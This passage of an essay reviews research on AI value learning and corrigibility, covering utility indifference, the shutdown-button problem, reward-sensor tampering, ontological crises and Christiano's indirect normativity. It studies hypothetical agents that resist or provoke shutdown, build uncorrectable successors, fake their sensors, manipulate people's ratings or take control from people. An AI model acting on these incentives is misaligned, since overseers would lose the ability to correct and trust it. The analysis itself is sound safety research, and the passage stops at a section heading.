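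Making the AI falsely believe that X is impossible would produce much the same behaviour as indifference, which alters only what the AI values. But the LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues that a superintelligence might work out that people had altered its beliefs, and might change them back because it would still prefer to avoid X.

Armstrong's 2015 paper applies the same correction to learning. Suppose an agent that maximizes u is about to receive a signal to maximize v instead. When it switches, its utility becomes

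v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

The signal to switch from utility function u to v passes through a device with a tiny chance of permanently blocking it, so the switch might never happen. If the agent expects 3 from v and would have expected 10 from u, it adds 7 after the switch. If it arranges for an easier v, worth 8, the added amount falls to 2 and it still expects 10. Armstrong proves that the agent pursues u until the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change.

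The drawback of this neutrality is that the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for the smallest gain in what it values now. Armstrong accepted this as a consequence of indifference but conceded that it might be undesirable. An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers the signal, and might take it apart for materials.

### The shutdown button and the agent's successors

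These weaknesses became central in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a report that MIRI first released in 2014. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive them, should repair broken safety measures, and may build only corrigible successors.

Uncertainty about the utility function does not make an agent accept correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent may be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off to stop it drugging them. It uses what people tell it to learn what meets the programmers' definition of satisfaction, but the definition itself is wrong. Soares and colleagues also reject adding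 penalties for deception, because the agent would then search for ways of misleading people that the penalties do not cover.

They study a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It should pursue a normal utility function U_N if they have not, and a shutdown function U_S if they have. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference website, calls this kind of switch the most basic form of value learning from observation, since the agent learns which of two functions to follow by observing the button.

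The report lists five properties the agent should have. The agent should shut down when the programmers press the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. It should build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should maximize U_N.

Giving shutdown a fixed utility does not achieve this. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and manipulating them reduces the agent's utility by 1 if it keeps running. If shutdown is worth 4, leaving them alone has an expected utility of 7 and making sure they never press the button gives 9, so the agent prevents the press. If shutdown is worth 16, leaving them alone gives 13 and making sure they press it gives 16, so the agent provokes them and might even do something harmful to alarm them. Setting the value of shutdown to 10 removes both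 incentives, but only until the expected value of normal operation changes.

Armstrong's correction can follow those changes. In the report's version, after a first action a the agent adds to U_S the amount

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The expected utility of a is then E[U_N | not pressed; a] in both cases. The agent shuts down when it sees the button pressed, because f(a) is fixed by then and cannot affect its last choice. It also will not give up anything to change the probability of a press. But before the press it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will press the button. This leads to two failures.

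One problem concerns the agent's successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines. If the software obeys shutdown commands, normal operation is worth 9.9, and pressing the shutdown button halts the machines safely, which is worth 0 under U_S. If the software ignores shutdown commands, normal operation is worth 10, and pressing the button leaves the machines running, which is worth −1,000 under U_S. The correction f(a) is 9.9 for the safe software and 1,010 for the dangerous software. If the button is pressed, the agent therefore expects 0 + 9.9 = 9.9 from the safe software and −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 from the dangerous software. It chooses the dangerous software to gain 0.1. The correction cancels any loss under U_S, however large, so the agent will not give up even a little value in normal operation to keep its successors correctable.

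The other failure is that the agent can use the button to exclude bad outcomes from its expected utility. Suppose U_N gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent that same value when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. More generally, it may take very risky gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever it doesn't win.

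Soares and colleagues thought the second failure might be fixable. The agent reasons from what it would learn if the button stayed unpressed, and it might avoid the mistake by instead considering what would happen if someone intervened to keep the button unpressed. The failure with successors looked harder to fix, because indifference works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses at shutdown. That failure also revealed a conflict between the report's requirements. An agent that maximizes U_N before a press cannot also give up some U_N to keep its successors obedient, and nobody had said how much it should give up. The report concluded that the shutdown problem was wide open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

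*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) accepts the incentive that the report tried to remove. It recommends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes control it will turn itself off instead of harming people. The paper acknowledges the report's warning that such an AI may manipulate people into pressing the button, but argues that the danger is less serious than it seems. This is more plausible if the AI can press the button itself, because otherwise frightening its operators may be the quickest way to get shut down.

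### Where the evidence gets its meaning

Dewey's formula requires P(U | h), but he did not specify how to obtain it. An agent can treat a person's smile, order or button press as evidence about values only if someone specifies how people with different values would behave. Even with this specification, two candidate utility functions that predict the same evidence always keep the same relative probability, so only the prior can favour one over the other. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example illustrates the same difficulty. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses similar open problems for systems that learn values from labelled examples.

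*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gave a partial answer. It kept the reward signal but treated it as evidence about the true utility function instead of as the goal. A person with the true utility function u* observes the state s of the world and issues a reward equal to u*(s). The agent receives a reward r, which equals u*(s) unless the agent has tampered with its sensor. It then rules out every candidate utility function u for which u(s) ≠ r.

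This change alone does not stop the agent from seizing the reward signal as an ordinary reward agent would. Every surviving candidate gives the state exactly the utility r, so the agent's expected utility equals its expected reward. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare two predictions. The first, B(r | s), is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. The second, C(r | s), is the total probability of the candidates that give s the utility r. If the sensor is accurate, the two should agree. The agent may take an action only if they agree in every state that could result from it.

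In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. Candidate u₁, with probability 2/3, assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to a loss. Candidate u₂, with probability 1/3, assigns them 0 and 1. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show 1. It treats this reading as proof that u₂ is right, so it values the plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0. The restriction rules out this plan because the agent would be certain to observe a reward of 1 in a state where its candidates give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an unaltered sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

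The general proof uses a version of Armstrong's conservation principle, under which the expected later probability of each candidate utility function equals its present probability for any permitted action. The value of an action then depends only on the states it leads to and the present probabilities of the candidates, not on the reward signal. The agent can still learn, because the reward it receives changes its beliefs. In a small simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. The restricted agent kept to the permitted actions, which in most settings left every sensor accurate.

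This is useful progress on tampering because the designer does not have to list the actions that count as cheating. The test can still miss some tampering, since a sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, where both candidates predict 0. Everitt and Hutter prove only that the agent has no incentive to tamper, and only for a single action followed by a single reward. The designer must also find a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions whenever the sensor has not been tampered with, and they left open how to do this reliably.

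The larger gap is the assumption that the person's reward is exactly u*(s). People reward what they notice and understand, so a worker who hides a fault may earn more than one who reports it. An agent that treats such rewards as perfect evidence will learn to value hidden faults, even if its sensor is accurate. The mathematics protects the evidence from the agent, but the designer still has to connect that evidence to what people value.

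Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalize AIXI from rewards to a wider class of utility functions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. Researchers sometimes read the missing share as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that reading it as ignorance is equally natural. The choice can affect the agent's decisions. Suppose continuations with a total probability of 0.9 have an average utility of 0.8. A cautious agent that reads the missing 0.1 as ignorance might assign it a utility of 0, for an overall value of 0.72. An agent that reads it as death, and assigns a utility of 0.5 to a life cut short at that point, gets 0.77. Both agents know their utility function, so this work does not supply the probabilities that Dewey left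 unspecified.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study what an agent that is uncertain about its own values gains by refining them before it acts. By a standard result, free information about facts never lowers the expected value of a decision. In the example with actions A and B, a free and honest answer about values also raises the expected utility, from 0.70 to 0.97. But the result extends to values only if the agent's present values equal the average of the values it expects to have later. Armstrong's agent violates this condition when it knows that the answer will be "cake" but has not yet changed its mind, so it would rather not ask.

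## Hibbard's designs: utility defined on a learned model of the world

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) pointed out that the weighted sum in Dewey's value learner is a single function of the history. A designer might as well write that function directly until someone specifies where the probabilities P(U | h) come from. Hibbard's own designs, which he developed from 2012 onwards, do specify a mechanism. The agent learns a model of the world from its history, and its utility depends on the state of the world in that model. He called this a model-based utility function and intended it to stop agents from using the delusion box, which lets them rewrite their own observations.

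### The two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard illustrated the idea with his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting. He judged their well-being from his mental model rather than from what he could see. Because he cared about them, he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

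In the first step, the agent keeps only the most probable program given its history h, as in Hibbard's finite alternative to AIXI's mixture:

λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the agent's actions. The prior ρ(q) is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of q in bits. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the fair-coin program is even one bit shorter, the agent chooses it. After 100 observations, 80 of them 1s, the agent would choose the 0.8 program even if it were 27 bits longer.

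The winning program, q₀, has internal states that the agent may never observe, such as where the dogs are. Let z be one possible history of these states. In the second step, the agent averages over all of them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

The function u_q₀ gives the utility a history would have if the hidden states were z. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the dogs are content, which is worth 1, and 0.1 that they are not, which is worth 0, the history's utility is 0.9.

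The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard's solution is for the designer to provide a specification, such as a description, a photograph or a table of numbers. Once the agent has a model, a matching program searches it for whatever fits the specification. In one of his examples, the utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Until time step M, the agent follows a separate training function that makes it explore, and then switches to its permanent goal.

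### Two small worlds with a delusion box

Hibbard tested the design on two invented worlds. The first has three variables, s, r and v, each either 0 or 1. At each step, r copies the previous value of s, and v copies the previous value of r. s becomes 1 if exactly one of r and v was 1 at the previous step, and 0 otherwise, but one time in a hundred it takes the opposite value. Without these exceptions, the variables repeat a cycle of seven steps.

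| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, which the agent observes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r, which is hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v, which the agent observes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On any step the agent can replace both observations with values it chooses, and this ability serves as the delusion box in this world. At each step it also guesses the value of the variable it does not observe. Its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if not.

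The agent must first discover a hidden variable. Two variables have only four combinations, so they cannot produce a seven-step cycle on their own. If the agent writes its own observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues uninterrupted, so its position must be stored outside the observations. Hibbard wrote a short program that checked 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the rule above reproduced the sequence. He argues that after enough training the agent is very likely to learn this model, though coincidences could mislead it.

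While the agent watches the world, it can always guess r correctly, because r is the s that it saw one step earlier. If it uses the box, it has to calculate s instead of seeing it. The first such guess is right with probability 0.99, but errors accumulate, and the probability falls to about 0.66 after 100 steps and keeps falling towards 0.5. The box lets the agent make its observations show anything, but the agent's model represents them as copies of its own actions. The agent learns nothing about r from them, so using the box can only lower its utility.

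In the second world, the agent's goal concerns something it can observe. A variable keeps its value for four steps, then changes to a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always uses the delusion box, the average is 0.5.

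These results do not contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents computed utility from observations alone. Hibbard's agent also takes account of its actions, so it knows which observations it has faked. But it values observing the world only for estimating the state of its model. In the second world it needs to look only once every four steps, and it loses nothing by using the box on the other three. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe. He says that he has given examples, not a proof for any broad class of agents.

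In his note of April 2013, Hibbard added that the method needs an accurate model. He argued that an agent with a poor model would have serious failures much simpler than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The method does need an accurate model, but the designer's specification must also pick out the right part of it.

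### When the specification no longer fits

A specification may match nothing in the learned model, or it may match several things. Hibbard accepts that the agent then either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. He expects the approach to work for agents in the physical world, because their designers know much about what the world contains. But the matching program is a recognizer, like the one in his 2001 proposal, so Yudkowsky's objection about smiley faces applies to it too.

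Even a correct match may not last if the agent replaces its model with a better one, a problem Peter de Blanc examined in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology, in his sense, is the set of states and objects in the agent's model. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent then has an ontological crisis, in which it cannot evaluate any plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new model.

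AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to the rewards it observes, and the set of possible observations never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a designer cares about the world, and the reward is only a proxy for it. A goal defined on observations survives any change of model but gives the agent a reason to use the delusion box. The designer can remove that reason by defining the goal on a model, but the goal may then lose its meaning when the model changes.

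De Blanc translates a goal using a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state, and the agent averages the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. A second map goes in the other direction. His program searches for the two maps that make the models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for the effects of actions and for what the agent will observe.

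De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The third row of the table gives his result, and the last row applies the same map to a different goal.

| New place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
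| Matching old place | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the new right end, which is the natural answer. The answer for the other goal is less clear. Suppose the maker wanted the agent at the third place because a lamp stood there. In the longer corridor, the lamp might be at place 3 or place 4. Neither model includes the lamp, and the map depends only on how the agent moves and what it sees, so the method can preserve the structure of the goal but not the maker's reason for it.

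De Blanc called his method for handling ontological crises ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large models. His search found several different solutions from random starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs. Hibbard lets the match between specification and model change as the agent learns, but he does not describe the algorithms that do the matching. An ontological crisis could therefore still change what his agent pursues.

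### Learning first and acting later

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard turned to harm that an agent does while pursuing its goal. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives", and Bostrom called them instrumental goals. Hibbard preferred "unintended instrumental actions", because the utility function is already the agent's whole motivation. On this view, the remedy is a better utility function, since there is no separate drive to suppress.

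A slightly wrong utility function is still dangerous, and Hibbard did not trust people to write one. His book describes an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they preferred it. Hibbard noted that translation programs that learn from large samples of real language do better than those that use rules written by linguists, and he concluded that AI should learn human values statistically too. This approach is circular, because learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, which is safe only if it already has the right values.

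Hibbard's solution was to separate learning from acting. The first-stage agent only learns a model of the world, using the formula for λ(h). It has no utility function, makes no predictions and takes no actions except to report the model at the end. An accurate model must also cover how people respond to an AI's actions, so other AI systems with roughly human-level intelligence act in the first-stage agent's place and converse with people while it observes. A second-stage agent then uses the finished model to choose actions.

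Hibbard offers a proof that the first-stage agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. He treats the score P(h₀ | q) · ρ(q) as an implicit utility function. The score depends only on the program q and the agent's observed history h₀, which is complete before the calculation starts. The report therefore cannot change h₀, and the agent cannot improve its score by reporting anything other than the best program. The history might contain enough information to predict how people will use the report, but the agent does not predict this and so cannot try to influence it.

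The argument is valid for this calculation, and Hibbard says the result may seem obvious. How much safety the result provides depends on the rest of the design.

The proof applies when the system reports the exact best program, which only an impossibly long search can find. A real system would have to use a faster learning method that finds a good program but perhaps not the best one. Several programs might then be good enough, and which one the system reports would depend on the method's internal workings, which the proof does not cover.

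Hibbard also assumes that the surrogates are safe. In the book he gives each surrogate one person to talk to and forbids contact between surrogates, so that none can form a model of society. This limits what a single surrogate can do, but a human-level AI could still deceive or manipulate the one person it knows. The surrogates also influence the data. A surrogate that flatters people may bring out different values from one that argues with them, and the first-stage agent will model whatever it observes.

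The people who receive the report are a further risk. The book begins with an imaginary company, Omniscience, whose AI talks to all its customers and learns how they influence one another. The company can use this knowledge to spread ideas and promote policies that benefit it. A successful first stage would produce a model at least as detailed, and the proof places no limit on what its owners do with it. Hibbard wrote in 2012 that he thought the greater danger was people using advanced AI against each other in military and economic competition.

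### Asking modelled people to rate the future

The second-stage agent has to turn the model into a utility function. The model can predict what each person would say, so the agent can question simulated people without anyone needing to understand how the model represents human values. At first Hibbard had the agent ask each simulated person to rate their recent experience in a possible future from 0 to 1. He saw that the agent could raise these ratings by altering people, the same fault as in his 2001 proposal.

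He therefore took the ratings from people as they were when the second-stage agent began to act. The agent runs two copies of the model, one set at that time and the other at the end of a possible future. It connects them so that the simulated person in the first copy can explore that future through images and sound before rating it. Most people would presumably give a low rating to a future in which a surgeon had altered their brain to make them content. The agent can't raise that rating by changing the person later, because the rating comes from the person as they were before it acted.

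The model involves chance, so the same simulated person may give different answers. The rating is their average:

rating = Σ P(z″ | z₀) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z₀)

Here z₀ is the model's state history up to the start, z″ is a continuation in which the person answers within a time limit, and w(z″) is the answer. The division leaves out continuations in which no answer comes in time. The agent also averages over the starting histories that fit the evidence.

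Hibbard fixes the set of people, D₀, for a similar reason. Suppose two people rate a future at 0.4 and 0.6, for an average of 0.5. If newcomers counted, the agent could create eight people who rate everything at 1 and raise the average to 0.9. People also have to remain in the average after they die. In Hibbard's book, anyone the model predicts will be dead at the time of the rating counts as 0. This corrects a fault that Hibbard noticed in 2001 in using average happiness. If two people's ratings are 0.9 and 0.3, the second person's death lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.45 instead of raising it to 0.9.

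The agent then combines the ratings:

utility = Σ f(rating of person d) / |D₀|

The function f rises over the whole range from 0 to 1, but less steeply at higher ratings. Hibbard does not choose a particular function, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 fits his description. The following table applies it to two people, one much less satisfied than the other.

| Future | First person's rating | Second person's rating | Plain average | Average using f |
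|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.580 |
| Help the first person | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.643 |
| Help the second person | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.627 |

The agent helps the first person because f gives more weight to an increase when the rating is low. A plain average would lead it to help the second person, whose rating can rise by more. Hibbard compares the effect of f to progressive taxation.

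He also considered using only the lowest rating, a rule he took from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. In this example, the rule would make the agent prefer an improvement of 0.01 for the first person to any improvement for the second. If the first person could never be satisfied, the agent would have no reason to help anyone else. Hibbard thought the rule was politically unrealistic and chose f as a compromise.

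The scale from 0 to 1 is meant to give everyone equal weight, like one vote per person, though Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's ratings. A person's weight also depends on how they use the scale. Someone who rates acceptable futures at 1 and all others at 0 will affect the agent's choices far more than someone who cares just as much but keeps their ratings between 0.4 and 0.6.

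Hibbard could not prove that the second-stage agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argued that no unintended instrumental action would cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction a rating near the minimum. This rules out a plan that is certain to end in extinction, but not one that risks it. If extinction has a utility of 0, a plan with a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a utility of 0.9 otherwise has an expected utility of 0.891, so the agent will prefer it to a safe plan with a utility of 0.8.

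The argument also assumes that the simulated people would judge unfamiliar futures as real people would. They explore only a short period at the end of each future, so they may miss a danger that has not yet appeared. If the model overestimates how much people would like some strange future, a search through a huge number of futures may well find it. Yudkowsky's objection to the recognizer therefore applies to the simulated people too.

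### Agents that model themselves

Ratings from a fixed moment become outdated. Hibbard asked whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today, and concluded that the agent must update its utility function as people change. The people already on the list would decide by consensus whom to add. But an agent that maximizes today's ratings may regard a future update as a loss and try to prevent it. Hibbard called this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, and designed the self-modelling agent to try to remove it.

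The design also addresses limited computing power. An agent with little power may benefit from getting more, but it cannot work out exactly what it would do with the extra power, since that calculation would already require it. Hibbard's agent learns from experience instead. At the present time t, it looks back at each earlier step i and adds up the utility that followed:

value of step i = [Σ γ^(j−i) · u(h_j)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), with j running from i to t

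The discount γ works as before. The division makes long and short records comparable. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the utility is 0.5 at every step, the value is 1 whether the record covers two steps or two hundred. The agent learns a model that predicts these values from its actions and takes the action with the highest predicted value. If higher values have usually followed when it acquired more memory, it will expect more memory to help again. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises with search depth regularly enough for people to predict how an improved program will perform.

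In the book, the agent can also choose to act at random. Hibbard explains this with a game in which two players each place a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choices the other can predict always loses, but one who chooses at random wins half the time. In his simulations, players gained memory when they won and lost it when they were beaten. Under a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the memory and the other never recovered. The self-modelling agent records that it acted at random but does not give its value model the resulting action, so it can learn the value of being unpredictable.

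The new design brings back the question of whose ratings to use, and Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, describes a problem with each of two answers. If people as they were just before each action rate what follows, the agent learns to follow human values as they develop. But people it has changed will rate its later actions, which gives it an incentive to make them easier to please. If the agent uses the same people's ratings for every step, this incentive disappears, but it may try to stop its designers from switching to later people's ratings as scheduled.

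Hibbard chose the ratings from just before each action and added a test for manipulation. The agent compares the value people would have given the events that followed an action, before the action, with the value they give those events at each later time. If people later value the events more highly, the action may have changed their values. An action that fails the test gets a value of 0 in the record.

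Hibbard suggests three versions of the test. Suppose people before the action would have valued the events at 0.5, and people at the next three steps value them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The differences are −0.2, 0 and +0.1.

| Condition for passing | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No difference is above 0 | The largest is +0.1 | Fails |
| The sum of the differences is not above 0 | −0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.1 | Passes |
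| The sum is not above 0 when later differences count for more | 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.1 = +0.1 | Fails |

The test measures what changed after an action, whether or not the action caused it. People's values also shift because of their friends, their age or the news. Under the strictest condition, a single rise at any later time gives the action a value of 0, so many harmless actions would probably fail in a long record. The test also cannot distinguish manipulation from education. If an agent teaches people to read music and they come to value concerts more, the figures are the same as if it had drugged them into enjoying concerts.

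The test also applies only to past actions. To avoid manipulating people in future, the agent's model has to generalize from the actions that received a value of 0 to new actions of the same kind. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that it would, and suggested estimating the probability instead. He expected practical AI to rely on statistical learning, so safety might have to rest on confidence levels rather than logical proofs. Such an estimate would be based on the forms of manipulation in the agent's record, but an agent that keeps gaining computing power is likely to find others.

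## Christiano's definition of the goal by a hypothetical person's deliberation

Hibbard still had to decide whose ratings his agent would count and how it would combine them. Another approach, which Bostrom called indirect normativity, leaves such decisions to a process of reflection and defines the AI's goal as whatever would result from it. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining an AI's values as those a rational agent would hold under idealized conditions. The designer has to describe the reflection but does not need to know its conclusion.

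Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. In a simple case, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who extrapolates his wish gives him box B. The proposal depends on people's extrapolated wishes agreeing on much harder questions. *Superintelligence 23*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, cites the mathematician Olle Häggström's concern that nobody can faithfully turn human values into anything coherent. Even one person might reach different values depending on their mood when they first heard an argument.

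### A person, a place to think and a number

Yudkowsky described his process in ordinary language, but Paul Christiano tried to define one mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He wrote most of it while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

The definition starts with researchers recording a large amount of detailed data, D, about how one real person's brain responds to various inputs. It then takes every program that reproduces D and gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does with environments, so the shortest ones dominate. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide for the same reading group, therefore describes the virtual person as the simplest system that would match the data.

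Christiano then puts the virtual person in an imaginary environment with an enormously powerful computer. They can run any program, including copies of themselves, and take as long as they need to decide what is valuable. Their final output defines the AI's utility. He thought this output would probably be a single number, U, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI's actions can affect U if the calculation includes them. For example, the virtual person might use the computer to simulate the world in which the AI acts and score what happens there.

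This definition avoids several problems with earlier proposals. A reward agent can raise its utility by tampering with a sensor, but no sensor reading appears in the definition of U. The AI can't alter the brain data either, because its makers record them in advance. An ontological crisis is also less of a threat, because the definition is purely mathematical and doesn't mention atoms or anything else that a better theory of physics might remove. The virtual person has to decide what matters in whatever kind of world the AI turns out to be in.

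Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He said readers would not want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition would let people state their objections precisely.

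### Acting on a goal that nobody can compute

One early reader compared the proposal to fixing global warming by building a city on the Moon devoted to the task. Another replied that the AI only has to reason about what the deliberation would conclude, without anyone running it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of Christiano's proposal, offers the number of primes below 2^(2^100) as a mathematical comparison. This number is easy to define, but finding it by counting up to 2^(2^100) is infeasible. A standard theorem gives a good estimate, that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime.

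The AI could estimate U in a similar way. For example, it might be 98 per cent confident that the virtual person would conclude that the lives of existing people matter greatly, and assign the other 2 per cent to some conclusion under which they do not.

| Plan | Utility if existing people matter | Utility if they do not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle the Earth to build computers that calculate U | 0 | 1 | 0.020 |
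| Leave people in charge and learn from them | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.792 |
| Take control, keep everyone safe and expand | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.892 |

Some readers worried that the AI would consume the universe to compute its goal. In this example, it rejects that plan because it is already fairly sure that the goal would count against doing so. But it also takes control away from people, since this lets it expand faster and protects it from their mistakes. Years later, Christiano similarly concluded that an AI that effectively optimized an indirect definition of his long-term values would probably disempower him in the short term. The definition is meant to produce good outcomes in the end, but it doesn't require the AI to accept correction along the way.

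The example depends heavily on the figure of 98 per cent. An AI might become good at engineering or hacking before it could make sensible guesses about a hypothetical philosopher, and so be dangerous while its estimates of U were still poor. Christiano's answer was that people can reason about the outcome of the deliberation, so an AI as intelligent as people can too. If it is unsure, it can watch people or ask them. The AI has to understand roughly what the definition is for, but it does not have to predict the details.

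Christiano had doubts about this answer. To learn about U from people, the AI must realize that U's definition came from people like the ones it sees. An AI that gives simpler possible environments more weight might instead conclude that it is in a simulation whose makers have strange motives, and draw quite different conclusions about U. Christiano expected that a properly formulated decision theory would avoid the problem, but he did not have one. His approach also requires specifying what makes an estimate of an uncomputable deliberation reasonable, a question related to his work on probabilistic logic.

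The objection about timing looks weaker today than it did in 2012. Language models can already predict how a thoughtful person would judge a plan to kill everyone, and they acquired this ability along with the ability to program. However, nobody knows how to make such a model pursue a goal defined by a mathematical formula.

### Whether the data pick out the person

Even an AI that reasons perfectly about U will do harm if U describes something other than the person's deliberation. The definition relies on the simplest programs that match the brain data, and those programs may not model the person at all.

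The laws of physics may be much shorter to write down than a direct description of a brain, which would have to cover trillions of connections. A short program could therefore describe the whole universe and then point to the equipment that recorded D. This program reproduces D perfectly, but it models the equipment rather than the brain. If the virtual environment supplies inputs that would break the real equipment, the definition of the AI's goal will depend on the output of broken equipment. As with Yudkowsky's smiley faces, more data may not help, because the deliberation takes place under conditions that nobody has recorded.

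A few months before his proposal, Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the program that matches the data may contain intelligent agents. These agents might realize that someone is using their behaviour to define something, and change the output to suit themselves.

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano developed this into a general argument about the universal prior, the kind of prior AIXI uses. Some very simple laws of physics may produce a universe with intelligent life and vast computing resources. The inhabitants could work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that one of the short programs in that prior describes their own universe, together with a rule for reading an output from some part of it. They could then control the program's predictions by controlling that part. They would first reproduce the data that the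 other agent has seen, so that the evidence never rules their program out. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they would write whatever serves their own aims.

Their program could outweigh the honest one because the inhabitants choose a recorder to imitate only from those that affect important decisions, while the honest program has to pick one out from everything in the universe. Suppose the honest program needs 400 bits for the laws of physics and 200 to pick out the recorder, for a total of 600. The inhabitants' program also needs 400 bits for the laws of their universe, plus 50 for the rule that reads its output. If the inhabitants have a 2^(−140) chance of choosing this particular recorder, that adds the equivalent of 140 bits, for a total of 590. Their program then has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the honest one. These figures are invented, and nobody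 knows how to calculate the real ones.

An ordinary predictor would have a chance to recover, because if the inhabitants make a false prediction about tomorrow's weather, the next observation rules out their program. But no observation tests Christiano's definition, because the deliberation is hypothetical. The inhabitants could match the brain data exactly and then dictate all of U, and a more intelligent AI would only follow their wishes more accurately.

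One possible repair is to penalize programs that take a long time to run, since the inhabitants' program has to simulate an entire universe. But the honest program may have to simulate one too, and a strong penalty could shift the weight to crude, fast models of the brain. Christiano has regarded his argument as possibly, rather than probably, correct about the advanced AI systems that people will actually build, which learn from data without using the universal prior. The argument applies much more directly to his 2012 definition, which explicitly refers to that kind of prior.

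### Whether the AI could influence the deliberation

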